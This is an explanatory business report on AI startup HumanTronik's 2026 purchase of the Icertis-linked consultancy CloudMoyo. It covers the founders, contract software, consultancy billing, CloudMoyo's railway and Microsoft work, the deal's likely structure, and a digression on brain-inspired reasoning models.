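# HumanTronik's acquisition of CloudMoyo

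## Icertis and the people behind the deal

HumanTronik, an artificial intelligence startup, has bought CloudMoyo, a technology consultancy that plans, builds and runs software systems for other companies. The two companies announced the purchase on 29 September 2026 in a press release that CloudMoyo (2026) issued from Bellevue, Washington, and San Francisco.

HumanTronik and CloudMoyo both have ties to Icertis, which sells contract software. Monish Darda co-founded Icertis in 2009 and HumanTronik in 2026. In between, he helped turn part of Icertis into a separate company, CloudMoyo, as Bishop (2026) reported in the GeekWire article *Icertis veterans reunite as AI startup HumanTronik acquires tech consultancy CloudMoyo*. Samir Bodas, who founded Icertis with Darda and ran it for about sixteen years, also co-founded CloudMoyo, and his family sold its CloudMoyo stake in the deal. Most public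 information about the people involved comes from their years at Icertis.

### What contract software does

Icertis makes contract lifecycle management software, which helps companies draft, negotiate, store and enforce their contracts. In a statement that SalesTech Star published, Bodas listed the stages of a contract's lifecycle as creation, negotiation, signature, and expiry or renewal. Companies can most easily neglect a contract after signing it, while it is in force.

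Suppose a food manufacturer signs a three-year contract for cardboard boxes at a dollar each. In any year in which it buys more than a million boxes, the supplier owes it a discount of 5% of that year's spending, provided that it sends a claim within sixty days of the year's end. The manufacturer's three factories each order 400,000 boxes, so they pass the threshold only when their orders are added together. The manager who negotiated the discount has since left, the signed contract is a PDF in the legal department's files, and the clerks who pay the invoices see only prices and quantities. Nobody sends a claim by the deadline at the beginning of March, and the manufacturer misses out on $60,000. The supplier hasn't broken the contract, because it owed the discount only if the manufacturer claimed it.

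Contract software handles this in three steps. The company first gathers its contracts in one place. Icertis says a company's contract data used to be scattered across 24 systems on average, according to Pulse 2.0's *Icertis Acquires Dioptra To Accelerate AI First Contracting Capabilities*, though Icertis sells software to solve this problem. The software then extracts the terms from the text and stores them as data, so that the discount clause becomes a supplier's name, a threshold, a percentage and a deadline. Finally, someone links those fields to the purchasing and payment systems. The software can then add up the boxes from all three factories, compare the total with the threshold, and send a purchasing manager a reminder in January with the amount to claim. Icertis describes its product in the same order in SalesTech Star, saying that it extracts the critical information, fits it to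 a common data model, and connects it to the systems that run finance, sales and procurement.

Linking the systems tends to take the most human labour. Every large company has its own mix of accounting and purchasing systems, often several of each after a few mergers, and someone has to find out where the box orders are recorded and under which supplier code. The trade uses "delivery" to mean the work of installing software, connecting it to a customer's data and getting it into use. Although Icertis is a software company, it still had to deal with delivery. Icertis' *Anand Subbaraman*, an official biography of the man who succeeded Bodas, lists consulting among his duties as chief operating officer, next to product and engineering. When Icertis announced the succession in August 2025, it also credited Bodas with building partnerships with the largest system integrators, the firms that large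 organisations hire to make their systems work together. A software founder who has spent years in that position has reason to care who does the delivery, which may help explain why Darda's next company might want its own consultancy. This is an inference from the nature of the business, and Darda has not stated it as a motive.

Icertis now prefers the phrase "contract intelligence", and much of its recent product work concerns AI. In 2025 it bought Dioptra, a startup whose AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) work on contracts before they are signed. According to Pulse 2.0, the agents read a company's existing agreements, use them to write a negotiation playbook, and then do the first review of each new contract. Darda was still Icertis's chief technology officer at the time, so he had some exposure to selling AI to large companies before HumanTronik.

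### Bodas and Darda

Bodas was born in Pune, India, and moved to the United States in 1982 to study computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. His first job was as a programmer at National Instruments, where he was the forty-second employee. "The startup bug bit me then, and incubated for 16 years," he said in 2021, as quoted in GeekWire's obituary of him. During those years, he earned a business degree from Wharton and spent seven years in sales and marketing at Microsoft, which he joined in 1992.

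The next part of his career matters most for CloudMoyo. The Org's *Samir Bodas*, a career profile, lists him at a startup called Imandi in 2000 and later at another, Jamcracker. In 2002 he became chief executive of Disha Technologies, which, according to the profile, grew fivefold in two years before Aztecsoft bought it in 2004. The profile gives no revenues, so Disha may still have been small. Bodas became chief executive of Aztecsoft in 2006. GeekWire describes both firms as IT services companies, which means that they sold engineers' time and skill rather than a product. Bodas had therefore run two companies in roughly the same business as CloudMoyo, and managed the sale of one of them, before he ran a software company.

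Darda came from the product side, having been an executive at BladeLogic, which made software for automating server management in data centres. He and Bodas met in 2009 and founded Icertis that year, when companies were only beginning to move their software to the cloud. In its statement on Bodas's death, Icertis calls the meeting serendipitous. Bodas became chief executive and Darda chief technology officer, and both held those jobs for more than fifteen years.

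They also set the company's values, known by the acronym FORTE, for fairness, openness, respect, teamwork and execution. Bodas had not always believed in company culture. He told an audience in Seattle in 2019 that when he left business school he thought culture "was all BS" and that people would put up with anything for enough money. Kellan Carter, who led the venture firm Ignition Partners' investment in Icertis in 2016, remembered a company meeting in India in 2017 at which Bodas asked the staff why they had chosen Ignition, and the whole room shouted "FORTE". Friends and investors telling stories in the week of Bodas's death were likely to be kind, but the stories fit with the fact that he and Darda kept working together, in two companies, for as long as Bodas was well enough.

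Several people in this circle have worked at Microsoft. Satya Nadella, now its chief executive, joined in the same year as Bodas and lived in the same apartment building, and the two later became co-owners of a professional cricket team, the Seattle Orcas. S. Somasegar, another Microsoft colleague from those years and now a venture capitalist, invested his own money in Icertis at an early stage. HumanTronik and CloudMoyo mention Microsoft in the first sentence of their announcement. The friendships may have brought in business, but GeekWire's obituary documents only the friendships themselves, the cricket team and Somasegar's investment.

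### How large Icertis became

In 2019 Icertis became the first company in contract lifecycle management to reach a valuation of $1 billion, according to GeekWire. Investors put $80 million into the company in March 2021 at a valuation of about $2.8 billion. Later that year, Bloomberg's *SoftBank Said to Near Icertis Stake Deal at $5 Billion Valuation* reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank was close to buying a stake from an earlier backer, Eight Roads Ventures, for about $80 million.

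An $80 million deal set the $5 billion valuation that people still cite for Icertis. At that valuation, $80 million buys only 1.6% of the company. One buyer and one seller agreed on the price near the top of a very good year for software companies. Bloomberg's sources also spoke of a possible stock market listing as early as 2022, but Icertis was still private in 2026, having raised more than $500 million in all.

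Revenue gives a firmer idea of Icertis's size. In August 2025 the company said it was approaching $350 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions customers hold at a given moment. It excludes one-off fees, such as those for installation. The figure is the company's own, and "approaching" is a vague, promotional word.

Icertis's customers are mostly very large organisations. In August 2025, more than a third of the Fortune 100, the hundred American companies with the highest revenue, used its software. After the end of that year, Icertis said its customers included one in five companies on the Fortune Global 500, the equivalent worldwide list. It named BMW, McDonald's and the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the American armed forces, among the customers it had won in 2025. These figures don't show how much each customer pays, or whether it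 uses the software throughout the organisation or in a single department.

"Icertis veterans" is a fair description of the people behind the 2026 deal, but Icertis's revenue and its customers, who include a third of the Fortune 100, remain with Icertis. Darda brings experience from his time there, and presumably many acquaintances among the people who buy software for large companies.

### Changes at the top and a possible sale

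Bodas was Icertis's only chief executive for its first sixteen years. On 7 August 2025, the company announced that he would become executive chairman and that Anand Subbaraman, the chief operating officer, would succeed him. Bodas gave his health as the reason. Subbaraman had joined Icertis in February 2024 from BrowserStack, which makes software-testing tools, and before that had run a banking-software business at Finastra.

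Bodas died of cancer on 29 January 2026, aged 61, according to Wharton Magazine. Darda paid tribute to him in Icertis's statement, which still listed Darda as chief technology officer. Darda started HumanTronik the same year.

On 11 February, less than two weeks after Bodas's death, Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank-Backed Icertis Is Said to Consider $5 Billion Sale* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that Icertis was working with the bank Goldman Sachs on a sale that could value it at as much as $5 billion. Buyout firms, which buy whole companies to sell them later, had shown preliminary interest. The same people stressed that Icertis had not decided anything and might not sell.

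"As much as" makes the $5 billion a maximum, and sources close to a seller have an incentive to set it high. It is about fourteen times the previous August's figure for annual recurring revenue. It also matches the 2021 price, so even at that maximum, investors who bought in then would have got only their money back after more than four years, leaving aside any special terms attached to their shares.

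In July 2026 Icertis announced that Subbaraman was leaving, less than a year after he took the job. GeekWire noted that the company gave no reason, and asked it for one. He stayed on as an adviser during the handover. Rajat Bahri, the chief financial officer, and Jim Moffatt, a board member, temporarily took his place. Moffatt, who had spent more than 35 years at Deloitte and had led its consulting business worldwide, also became chair of the board.

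These appointments do not clearly show that Icertis was preparing for a sale, although Bahri had been finance chief of Wish when it went public and of Jasper Technologies when Cisco bought it. Finance chiefs usually fill in when a chief executive leaves suddenly, and Icertis also announced in July that its board had hired a search firm to find a permanent successor. A board about to sell the company might well have left that choice to the new owner.

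After a search of about five months, Icertis (2026) named Sridhar Mullapudi as chief executive on 3 December 2026. He is the company's third permanent chief executive and the third within sixteen months. By early December, no report of a buyer or a completed deal had followed Bloomberg's February story about the sale. It is unclear whether the owners dropped the idea, failed to get their price or are still in talks.

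HumanTronik and CloudMoyo announced their deal while Icertis was under its two interim chiefs. The sale that Bloomberg described was of Icertis, and CloudMoyo had been a separate company since 2015. The dates are not enough to show that Icertis drifted after its founder died, or that his old partner left to recover what he could of the past.

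## HumanTronik and what it says it is building

By April 2026 Darda had stepped back from daily work at Icertis to start HumanTronik with Kabir Narang, an investor who had sat on Icertis's board. Icertis had still listed Darda as its chief technology officer at the end of January. Its profile page for him, *Monish Darda*, now gives his title as "Chief Mentor".

The earliest description of HumanTronik comes from a machine-written news summary of April 2026. According to the summary, the company wanted to build language models that work more like the human brain, and was hiring neuroscientists to help. The report behind the summary has not been found, so the wording may not be the founders' own. In its 29 September press release announcing the purchase of CloudMoyo, HumanTronik called itself an "enterprise AI platform", meaning software on which large organisations build and run AI applications.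 A company could do both, but no known source explains how the two are related.

### Narang's route to HumanTronik

Narang has spent most of his career as an investor. He studied mathematics at St. Stephen's College in Delhi and earned an MBA at Oxford, according to Singapore FinTech Festival's *Kabir Narang*, a speaker's profile. He worked as a management consultant for McKinsey in India and for the Boston Consulting Group in Washington, D.C. He began investing at the private equity firm Warburg Pincus, where he worked on Kotak Mahindra Bank and the hospital group Max Healthcare. He had also run his family's business, according to an older biography, Icertis' *Kabir Narang*.

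Narang got to know Icertis through his next employer, Eight Roads Ventures, one of Icertis's earlier backers. He led technology and financial services investments there and sat on the boards of several companies the firm had invested in, including Icertis. He then moved to B Capital, which invests in companies that are already growing fast, and Icertis listed him as a board member during his time there too. As a board member, he had followed Darda's work while at both firms.

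B Capital's *Kabir Narang* describes Narang as founding general partner and head of the firm's South and Southeast Asia team, based in Singapore. His Singapore FinTech Festival profile says he founded B Capital, though Facebook co-founder Eduardo Saverin and Raj Ganguly are usually credited as its founders. Narang left in 2025 and set up Compounding Capital, which invests his own money at first and is meant to take in outside investors later. The festival profile covers Compounding Capital but not HumanTronik, perhaps because HumanTronik did not exist yet.

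Neither founder's published biography includes neuroscience. Darda has a degree in mechanical engineering, and Icertis credits him with two patents on managing cloud computing resources and expertise in distributed systems, where many computers share one job. He also oversaw the development of Icertis's contract software and its use of AI. That experience is good preparation for building a platform for large companies, but the founders would need to hire people with the expertise to build brain-like language models, which fits the April account.

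### A research project or a platform

A large language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can write, answer questions and operate software. Training starts with the system predicting the next piece of a text, while an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to make the prediction a little better. Repeating this across trillions of words takes a great deal of computing power, and the developers of the most capable models spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Inventors can try a new design in a small model first, but they have to show that it still works in a larger one, and many promising designs don't.

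A platform company can skip all of that and pay for access to somebody else's model. The food manufacturer that missed its discount on cardboard boxes, for example, could set an AI agent to look for discounts it is owed. A typical enterprise platform would check which files the agent may open, fetch the discount clause and the three factories' purchase records, and pass them to a language model with instructions. The model would calculate what the supplier owes and draft a claim. The platform would then hold the draft until a manager approved it, and keep a record of each step in case the supplier disputed the figure. If a better model came out, the manufacturer could switch to it and keep the rest of the system.

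Such products generally work this way, but HumanTronik's may differ. No information has turned up about which models it runs on, the size of the company's staff or funding, or the names of any customers. Narang may have paid for the first months himself, since he was already investing his own money, but this is a guess.

Several explanations could reconcile the two descriptions. HumanTronik might sell a platform that runs on other companies' models while its researchers work on a new one, which would replace them if it succeeds. Or "more like the brain" might refer to the software around the model, such as a memory that stores how one claim went and retrieves that record when a similar claim comes in. That would cost much less to build and would not require a new kind of language model. The founders may also have changed their plans, as often happens at companies a few months old.

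The description in the 29 September press release deserves more weight because it is the company's own, it is more recent, and both companies had reason to check the release carefully. Buying a consultancy also makes more sense for a company building a platform, which somebody has to connect to each customer's systems, than for a laboratory studying the brain. The research may well continue, but outsiders can't tell whether it has made progress until HumanTronik publishes a model or a technical paper.

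### What "more like the brain" can mean

All neural networks, including language models, are loosely based on the brain. They consist of many simple units that add up signals from other units and pass on a result. Researchers who want a closer likeness differ widely in which features of the brain they copy.

Only a few of the brain's neurons are active at any moment, which neuroscientists call sparse coding. In 2021 MIT News described an AI company, Nara Logics, that had built this idea into its engine for exploring relationships in data. The engine answered a question by activating a small number of the objects in its dataset. Many large language models are now sparse too. They use a "mixture of experts", in which the model sends each piece of text through only a few of its specialised parts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about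 37 billion of them for each piece of text. Its engineers wanted to save computing power. A company that offered sparsity alone as a brain-like advance would be offering something its competitors already have.

Learning is another candidate. Developers train neural networks by measuring the error in the final answer and working backwards through every layer to find how much each parameter contributed to it. The brain has no obvious way to do this. Wilson of Nara Logics told MIT News that, according to neuroscientists, "each cell is making decisions on its own accord to an extent". Researchers have proposed many learning rules in which each connection changes based on nearby activity, but none has replaced the standard method for training large language models.

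People also keep learning while they work, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. A model that handles a company's supplier codes correctly one day has to retrieve them again the next. A large organisation would have uses for a model that retained what it learned, but training a network on new material tends to erase some of what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model that changes every day is also harder to audit, which matters to companies that use software to handle contracts and payments.

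A standard language model passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers once. To reason for longer, it has to write out intermediate steps and read them back. The brain's circuits, however, are full of loops, so a signal can go round many times before a person says or does anything.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore startup, published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, one of the best-known recent attempts to build such loops. There is no known link between their design and HumanTronik's, but theirs is useful here because outsiders later tested which of its parts mattered.

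Wang and colleagues based their model on the observation that different regions of the brain work at different speeds, with slower regions guiding faster ones. The model has a slow module and a fast module, each of which updates its own list of numbers, called its state. The slow module's state is H, the fast module's state is L, and the puzzle is x. The fast module repeatedly computes a new L from the current L, H and x. After T such steps, the slow module computes a new H from the old H and the latest L. The whole cycle runs N times, and the model computes its answer from the final H. With T = 4 and N = 3, the fast module updates its state twelve times and the slow module three times.

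A simple looping network tends to settle after a few steps, and further steps then change almost nothing. The two speeds are meant to solve this problem. When the fast module settles, the slow module updates, which in effect gives the fast module a new problem to work on.

Training a loop usually takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store every step to trace errors back through all of them. Wang and colleagues traced errors back only through the last update of each module, so memory use didn't grow with the number of steps. They added an outer loop in which the training procedure scores the answer after each complete run, adjusts the parameters and starts another run from where the last one ended. They also trained a small extra component to determine when to stop.

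The model had 27 million parameters, a tiny fraction of DeepSeek-V3's, and learned from about 1,000 examples per type of task. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model, scored 34.5%. The small model also solved 55% of a set of very hard sudokus, while the language models in the comparison solved none.

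The comparison was lopsided because Wang and colleagues had trained their model specifically on sudokus. The model fills in grids. It isn't a language model and can't read a contract or write an email.

They also looked for a resemblance to real brains. In the mouse cortex, activity in higher regions varies in more independent ways than activity in lower ones. The trained model had a similar gap between its slow and fast modules, but an untrained copy did not. The parallel is interesting, but it doesn't show that the two-speed structure produced the scores.

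### What produced the scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the ARC puzzles, tested that in August 2025 in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32% on puzzles the foundation keeps private, lower than in the paper but still very good for its size. The foundation then changed or removed one part at a time and measured the effect on the public puzzles.

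They replaced the two-speed structure with a transformer of the same size, using the standard design behind language models. The transformer scored within about five percentage points of the original, even though it hadn't been tuned for the task. The two-speed structure, which was the part of the design most grounded in neuroscience, therefore accounted for little of the result.

The outer loop mattered far more. Letting the model revise its answer once added 13 points, and eight passes instead of one doubled the score. This kind of refinement doesn't need a fast module and a slow one, and computer scientists had used it for decades without appealing to the brain, though one could fairly call it brain-like too, since people also go back over a problem.

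Much of the rest came from the training data. Wang and colleagues had trained their model on the few worked examples included with each ARC puzzle it would be tested on, though not on the answers to the test grids. When the foundation's researchers trained it on only those examples, without any other puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version. The model had mostly learned each puzzle separately, and had gained less from any general skill at finding rules. It also identified each puzzle by a number assigned in training, so it could not attempt a new puzzle without more training.

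In October 2025, in *Less is More*, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, dropped the biological argument and replaced the two modules with a single network of about 7 million parameters that repeatedly improved its own answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and solved 87% of the hard sudokus, beating the larger model on both.

Neuroscience may still have been useful, since it led Wang and colleagues to a design that others could simplify. But for a buyer, resemblance to a brain is not worth paying for in itself. If HumanTronik releases a brain-like language model, it would be worth asking for a comparison with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data and allowed the same number of attempts.

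## CloudMoyo and how it earns its money

CloudMoyo has sold its services since 2015, so far more information is available about it than about HumanTronik. Most of it comes from CloudMoyo's own press releases and brochures, which contain little financial information.

### The split from Icertis

In its early years, Icertis sold contract software but also built cloud systems for large businesses and had developed software for managing freight, according to Business Standard's *Icertis forms CluodMoyo [sic] to spin out cloud business* (2015). On 24 April 2015 Icertis announced that it was moving its cloud services business into a new company, CloudMoyo. Manish Kedia became chief executive and president, and Bodas became chairman while continuing to run Icertis. The announcement doesn't mention Darda, but Bishop credits him with helping Kedia to spin the company out.

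CloudMoyo's field was "ERP-surround" software. Large companies use enterprise resource planning (ERP) software for accounts, purchasing and payroll, and "surround" software handles whatever else they need. CloudMoyo was meant to build these surrounding systems on Microsoft's cloud for technology, life sciences and transport companies. Its first customers included Microsoft, Roche and Toyota.

The only reason Icertis (2015) gave for the split was to focus solely on contract software. Investors may have wanted this too. A week later, Icertis raised $6 million from Greycroft Partners and Fidelity Growth Partners India to develop and sell its contract software, as GeekWire reported at the time. (The Fidelity fund later became Eight Roads, where Narang worked.) Software investors generally prefer subscription revenue, which can grow much faster than payroll, and a services business would have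 made Icertis look less like a software company. Neither Icertis nor the investors gave this as a reason for the split.

Bodas gave Business Standard no financial details, so it is unclear who owned CloudMoyo at the start. Icertis may have kept a stake for a while, because CloudMoyo (2015) still called itself "an Icertis company" a month later.

### Size

CloudMoyo (2025) said in October that it employed over 50 AI experts and more than 100 analytics and cloud experts. The sum of these figures isn't a reliable total headcount, because the two groups may overlap and may leave out the consultants who install contract software. The company also said that its digital services arm had completed over 400 projects, or roughly forty a year since 2015. CloudMoyo is private, and no revenue figure was found.

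CloudMoyo's head office is in Bellevue, near Seattle, and it has what it calls an innovation centre in Pune. In 2019 it also listed offices in Jacksonville, Florida, and Overland Park, Kansas, a suburb of Kansas City, where its customer Kansas City Southern had its headquarters. Its recent press releases mention only Bellevue and Pune.

### How a consultancy bills

In the simplest arrangement, a consultancy charges clients by the hour or day, and its income depends on utilisation, the share of its employees' working hours that it can bill. Suppose a consultant works 1,800 hours a year and the firm charges $100 an hour. If clients pay for 66.4% of those hours, the consultant brings in about $120,000. At 75%, the consultant brings in $135,000 for the same salary.

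The 66.4% figure comes from research that Certinia cited in July 2026, calling the figure a historic low, according to Bacudo (2026), in *Certinia buys Moonnox to boost AI services delivery*. Certinia sells consultancies software meant to solve this problem, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious.

A consultancy can also quote a fixed price. If it charges $100,000 for a job it expects to take 1,000 hours and finishes in 800, it can sell the other 200 hours to another client. If the job takes 1,300 hours, it works 300 of them unpaid. Under outcome-based pricing, the client pays for a result. A consultant who recovered the food manufacturer's $60,000 discount might keep a tenth of it. Ghosh (2026) reported in *45% Cognizant's BPO Contracts Are Now Outcome-Based Projects* that nearly 45% of new outsourcing contracts at Cognizant, a much larger services company, now use outcome-based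 pricing. Those contracts are for running clients' routine business processes, where results are often easier to count than in a software project.

CloudMoyo's lines of work suggest that it has several kinds of income, but it doesn't publish its rates or how much of its work it bills by each billing method.

### What CloudMoyo sells

One of CloudMoyo's lines of business is installing Icertis's contract software and connecting it to customers' other systems. CloudMoyo had done this more than 250 times by 2021, according to a slide in its *Helping customers transform with resilience by innovating with apps at lightspeed* (2021). Its consultants link the software to Salesforce, where sales staff record their deals, and to SAP Ariba, which companies use for purchasing. Customers for this work include Investors Title, an insurer in North Carolina, and a large North American railway that CloudMoyo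 doesn't name.

In February 2026 CloudMoyo (2026) said it had completed a full installation for a "major global retailer" in 90 days, one of the fastest yet. The 2021 slide had already advertised 90-day installations, though those may have been smaller. This work depends on Icertis continuing to win customers and leaving installation to outside firms.

CloudMoyo also builds data systems on Microsoft Fabric, Microsoft's cloud service for storing, combining and analysing a company's data. Engineers bring data from the customer's separate systems into a shared store called OneLake. They write programs to clean and match the records so that, for example, a supplier listed under two spellings counts as one. Employees can see the results in charts and reports, and an AI agent can search the same data. The customer pays CloudMoyo to build the system, and also pays for the computing capacity that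 Fabric uses.

In October 2025 CloudMoyo named MSA Professional Services, an American engineering consultancy with over 500 staff in 18 offices, as a Fabric customer. MSA expected lower costs and a system that could grow with the business. The project was just beginning, and no account of the results has been found.

Since December 2025 CloudMoyo has also resold licences for Microsoft 365, the AI assistant Copilot and Microsoft's cloud computing service, Azure (CloudMoyo, 2025). Customers get a single bill for the licences and the consultants. Resellers usually keep only a small part of the licence price, but earning it takes little of their employees' time.

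Custom applications are CloudMoyo's fourth line of business. The company built a program for a Fortune 100 software company to manage its sales deals. By 2021 the program had 50,000 users in more than 150 countries and had handled over 125,000 deals, according to the slide. The customer could be Microsoft, which was already working with CloudMoyo in 2015, but this is a guess.

CloudMoyo sells some of its applications to more than one customer. Its railway crew software assigns crews to trains, accounting for qualifications, seniority and legal limits on working hours. CloudMoyo lists it on Microsoft's marketplace as a cloud product. The company can therefore write the software once and charge several railways for it, so part of its income may resemble a software company's. CloudMoyo's customers include the Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis, which chose the crew software in 2020.

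The last line of business is managed services, in which CloudMoyo runs and maintains a system for a fee after installing it. A service-level agreement sets the standard CloudMoyo has to meet, such as how quickly it must fix a fault. This work usually brings in steadier income than projects do, because projects end. CloudMoyo also offers to rescue stalled Icertis installations.

### Scheduling safety tests for a railway

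CloudMoyo's application for railway safety tests is one of its better-documented projects. American railways have to check regularly that their crews follow the operating rules. A supervisor might watch whether a crew obeys a signal or handles a switch correctly. A large railway has to plan thousands of these checks across many places and keep records for the regulator. One CloudMoyo case study describes a customer, an unnamed North American railway, that had been doing this on paper.

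According to CloudMoyo's product brochure *Rail Operational Testing System* (2019), the railway first loads its rules into the software. These include the General Code of Operating Rules, which many North American railways share, federal regulations, and the railway's own local rules. Managers use these rules to draw up test plans, which they can reuse and adapt for each region, and assign the tests to crew members.

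Supervisors then run the tests and record the results on a phone or tablet. *KCS Deploys CloudMoyo AI Platform*, an article by Vantuono in the trade magazine Railway Age, lists tests covering drugs and alcohol, signals, train movements and switching. The software sends alerts about major incidents by email or text message and can pass results to the railway's personnel system for follow-up. Managers get progress charts and reports for the regulator. If crews at one yard keep failing the same signal test, managers can spot the pattern and retrain them before there is an accident.

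Kansas City Southern and CloudMoyo announced in November 2019 that the railway company had finished introducing the system across its railways in the United States and Mexico (Kansas City Southern, 2019). They said that artificial intelligence and machine learning helped to create the test plans, but did not say what data the system learned from or how it chose the tests.

CloudMoyo said in its 2021 slide that it had "optimized" testing schedules for more than 7,000 crew members at one of North America's largest transport companies, probably Kansas City Southern. The only other named customer for the system, the St. Louis railway, is much smaller, but CloudMoyo may have had customers it didn't name.

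An executive at Kansas City Southern said the system was already giving a "significant productivity boost". Neither company published the hours saved, or the number of failed tests or accidents before and after the system's introduction. Canadian Pacific took over Kansas City Southern in 2023, and it is unclear whether the merged railway still uses the software.

### Microsoft's badges and an Icertis award

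In December 2025 CloudMoyo announced that it had become a Microsoft Solutions Partner for Data and AI. It described the designation as recognition of its technical skill, "measurable customer success" and responsible AI practices, but Microsoft's *Solutions Partner for Data & AI, Infrastructure, and Digital & App Innovation* bases the designation on a points score. A firm needs 70 points, which Microsoft calculates automatically. The firm gets ten points for each net new customer, to a maximum of 30, and up to four for each employee with the right certificates, to a maximum of 40.

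Three new customers and ten certified employees could therefore earn all 70 points, though the firm also needs at least one point for growth in its customers' use of Azure and one for deployments. For larger partners, a customer counts if it uses $1,000 of Azure services in one of the last two months; the threshold is $500 for small partners that mostly serve small businesses. The designation is reasonable evidence that CloudMoyo has trained staff and active customers, but a customer unhappy with its new system still counts as long as it keeps paying for Azure.

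CloudMoyo (2026) announced in July that it had become a Microsoft Fabric Featured Partner. Microsoft requires these partners to have five consultants with Fabric certificates, one completed project for an outside customer that has bought Fabric capacity, and a specialisation in analytics. To get the specialisation, a firm must already hold the Data and AI designation, pass a third-party audit, and have at least three customers that together have used $15,000 of Azure services in three months, according to Microsoft.

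The audit is the most demanding of these requirements because someone outside the firm has to examine its work. The spending requirement is tiny for a firm that serves Fortune 500 companies. The status isn't especially rare. AlphaBOLD, another consultancy that holds it, said there were around 150 American holders.

Icertis gave CloudMoyo its "Partnering for Scale" award in February 2026, and its head of partner sales praised CloudMoyo for consistently delivering good installations. Neither company published the criteria or said which other firms Icertis had considered. Icertis knows CloudMoyo's work well, but it has an interest in promoting the firms that install its software, and the two companies shared founders. An earlier award, for the highest "delivery NPS" among Icertis's partners in 2024, may be better evidence. NPS, or net promoter score, is based on how likely customers say they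 are to recommend a firm.

### AI work before the purchase

CloudMoyo worked with language models before HumanTronik bought it. By 2023 it was using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, along with Icertis's AI tools. In December 2025 it offered to build custom AI applications on models from OpenAI and other companies, and to help customers introduce Copilot. There is no known evidence that it trained a large language model of its own.

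In its February 2026 release about the Icertis award, CloudMoyo said a "proprietary Agentic AI Framework" supported its work on contracts. Consultancies often use "framework" to mean code they can reuse across projects. For AI agents, that code might handle the same permissions and record-keeping as an enterprise AI platform. CloudMoyo's framework may be similar, but the company hasn't published a technical description of it or named a customer that uses it.

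CrewWise, a railway assistant, is a more concrete example. In January 2026, CloudMoyo announced that Grupo México Transportes, which runs Mexico's largest railway network, would install CrewWise together with the crew software (*GMXT Launches AI-Powered Rail Operations Modernization*, 2026). CloudMoyo described CrewWise as a generative AI assistant for improving transport and distribution, but gave no example of a question it could answer or a task it could do. The railway had not yet installed the assistant, so there were no results to report.

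## The terms of the acquisition and who was on each side

HumanTronik already owned CloudMoyo by 29 September 2026. HumanTronik announced in a CloudMoyo press release that day that it "has acquired" the consultancy. A company that has signed a contract but not completed the purchase usually writes that it has agreed to acquire the business. Bishop reported the deal in GeekWire on 23 October, more than three weeks later.

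The companies may have signed the contract and completed the purchase on the same day, as often happens in small deals. Larger deals take longer, partly because the buyer has to notify the American competition authorities and wait for a response. In 2026 this requirement generally applied to deals worth about $134 million or more, which is probably more than a consultancy of CloudMoyo's apparent size would cost.

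### What changed hands

The Bodas family sold its stake, which suggests that HumanTronik bought CloudMoyo's shares rather than its assets, such as its software and customer contracts. In an asset purchase, the company is the seller and its shareholders keep their shares. A merger, in which shareholders give up their shares for cash or for shares in the buyer, would also fit the family's sale.

CloudMoyo is probably still the same legal company with a new owner. If so, a railway that licensed CloudMoyo's crew software would still have a contract with it, and CloudMoyo would still have any debts it had before the sale. Some contracts, however, let a customer leave if its supplier is sold.

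Manish Kedia remains CloudMoyo's chief executive, according to Bishop, so the CloudMoyo name was still in use in late October, at least for the subsidiary Kedia runs. HumanTronik may keep the name because customers and Microsoft know the consultancy by it, or may absorb the business later.

The Bodas family's stake dated from the company's early years. Samir Bodas was CloudMoyo's first chairman, and the financial data site Zonebourse still listed him as chairman in mid-2024. He died eight months before the announcement. It is unclear how large the family's stake was, who succeeded him, or who else sold shares. Kedia and Darda may have owned some, employees may have had share options, and Icertis may have kept a stake after the spin-out.

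### Price and payment

No price has been found, and it is unclear whether HumanTronik paid in cash, its own shares or both.

HumanTronik was founded the same year it bought CloudMoyo, so it is unlikely to have earned enough from customers to buy a consultancy with more than a hundred staff. The money could have come from its founders, outside investors or a bank lending against CloudMoyo's income. HumanTronik could also have reduced the cash it needed by giving the sellers shares or paying them in instalments.

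Cash would have been the simplest payment for the Bodas family if they wanted to leave the business. Kedia is staying, and buyers often ask a chief executive who stays to exchange some of his old shares for shares in the new owner, so that he still gains if the business does well. Another common arrangement is an earn-out, in which part of the price depends on later results. For example, HumanTronik might have paid $15 million upfront and promised $5 million more if CloudMoyo reached a revenue target within two years.

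Payment in HumanTronik shares would have made the price harder to judge, because both companies would have needed a valuation. If the two sides had valued HumanTronik at $80 million and CloudMoyo at $20 million, CloudMoyo's shareholders would have received 20% of the combined company. But if HumanTronik was worth only $30 million, the combined company would have been worth $50 million, and the sellers' share would have been worth $10 million instead of $20 million. A company a few months old has little revenue to base a valuation on, so an error that large is quite possible.

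### Darda's place in three companies

Several people in the deal had ties to more than one of the companies, and Darda had ties to all three.

| | HumanTronik | CloudMoyo | Icertis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monish Darda | Co-founder | Helped create it in 2015 | Co-founder, later "Chief Mentor" |
| Kabir Narang | Co-founder | No known role | Former board member |
| Manish Kedia | Runs its new subsidiary | Chief executive since 2015 | Helped spin CloudMoyo out of it |
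| Bodas family | No known role | Sold its stake | Samir Bodas co-founded and led it |

Bishop counts Bodas among CloudMoyo's founders, but Zonebourse names only Kedia and Darda. Zonebourse also dates the company to January 2015, three months before Icertis announced the split. The founders may have registered the company in January and announced it in April. Zonebourse misspells Darda's surname in its entry on Icertis, so its details may not be reliable, but both accounts place him at the start of CloudMoyo.

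Darda helped found CloudMoyo eleven years before the sale. He may have kept shares until then, sold them earlier or never had any. If he had neither shares nor a board seat by September 2026, he was simply a buyer who knew the business well. If he still had shares, the purchase was a related-party transaction, meaning a deal in which the same person has an interest on both sides.

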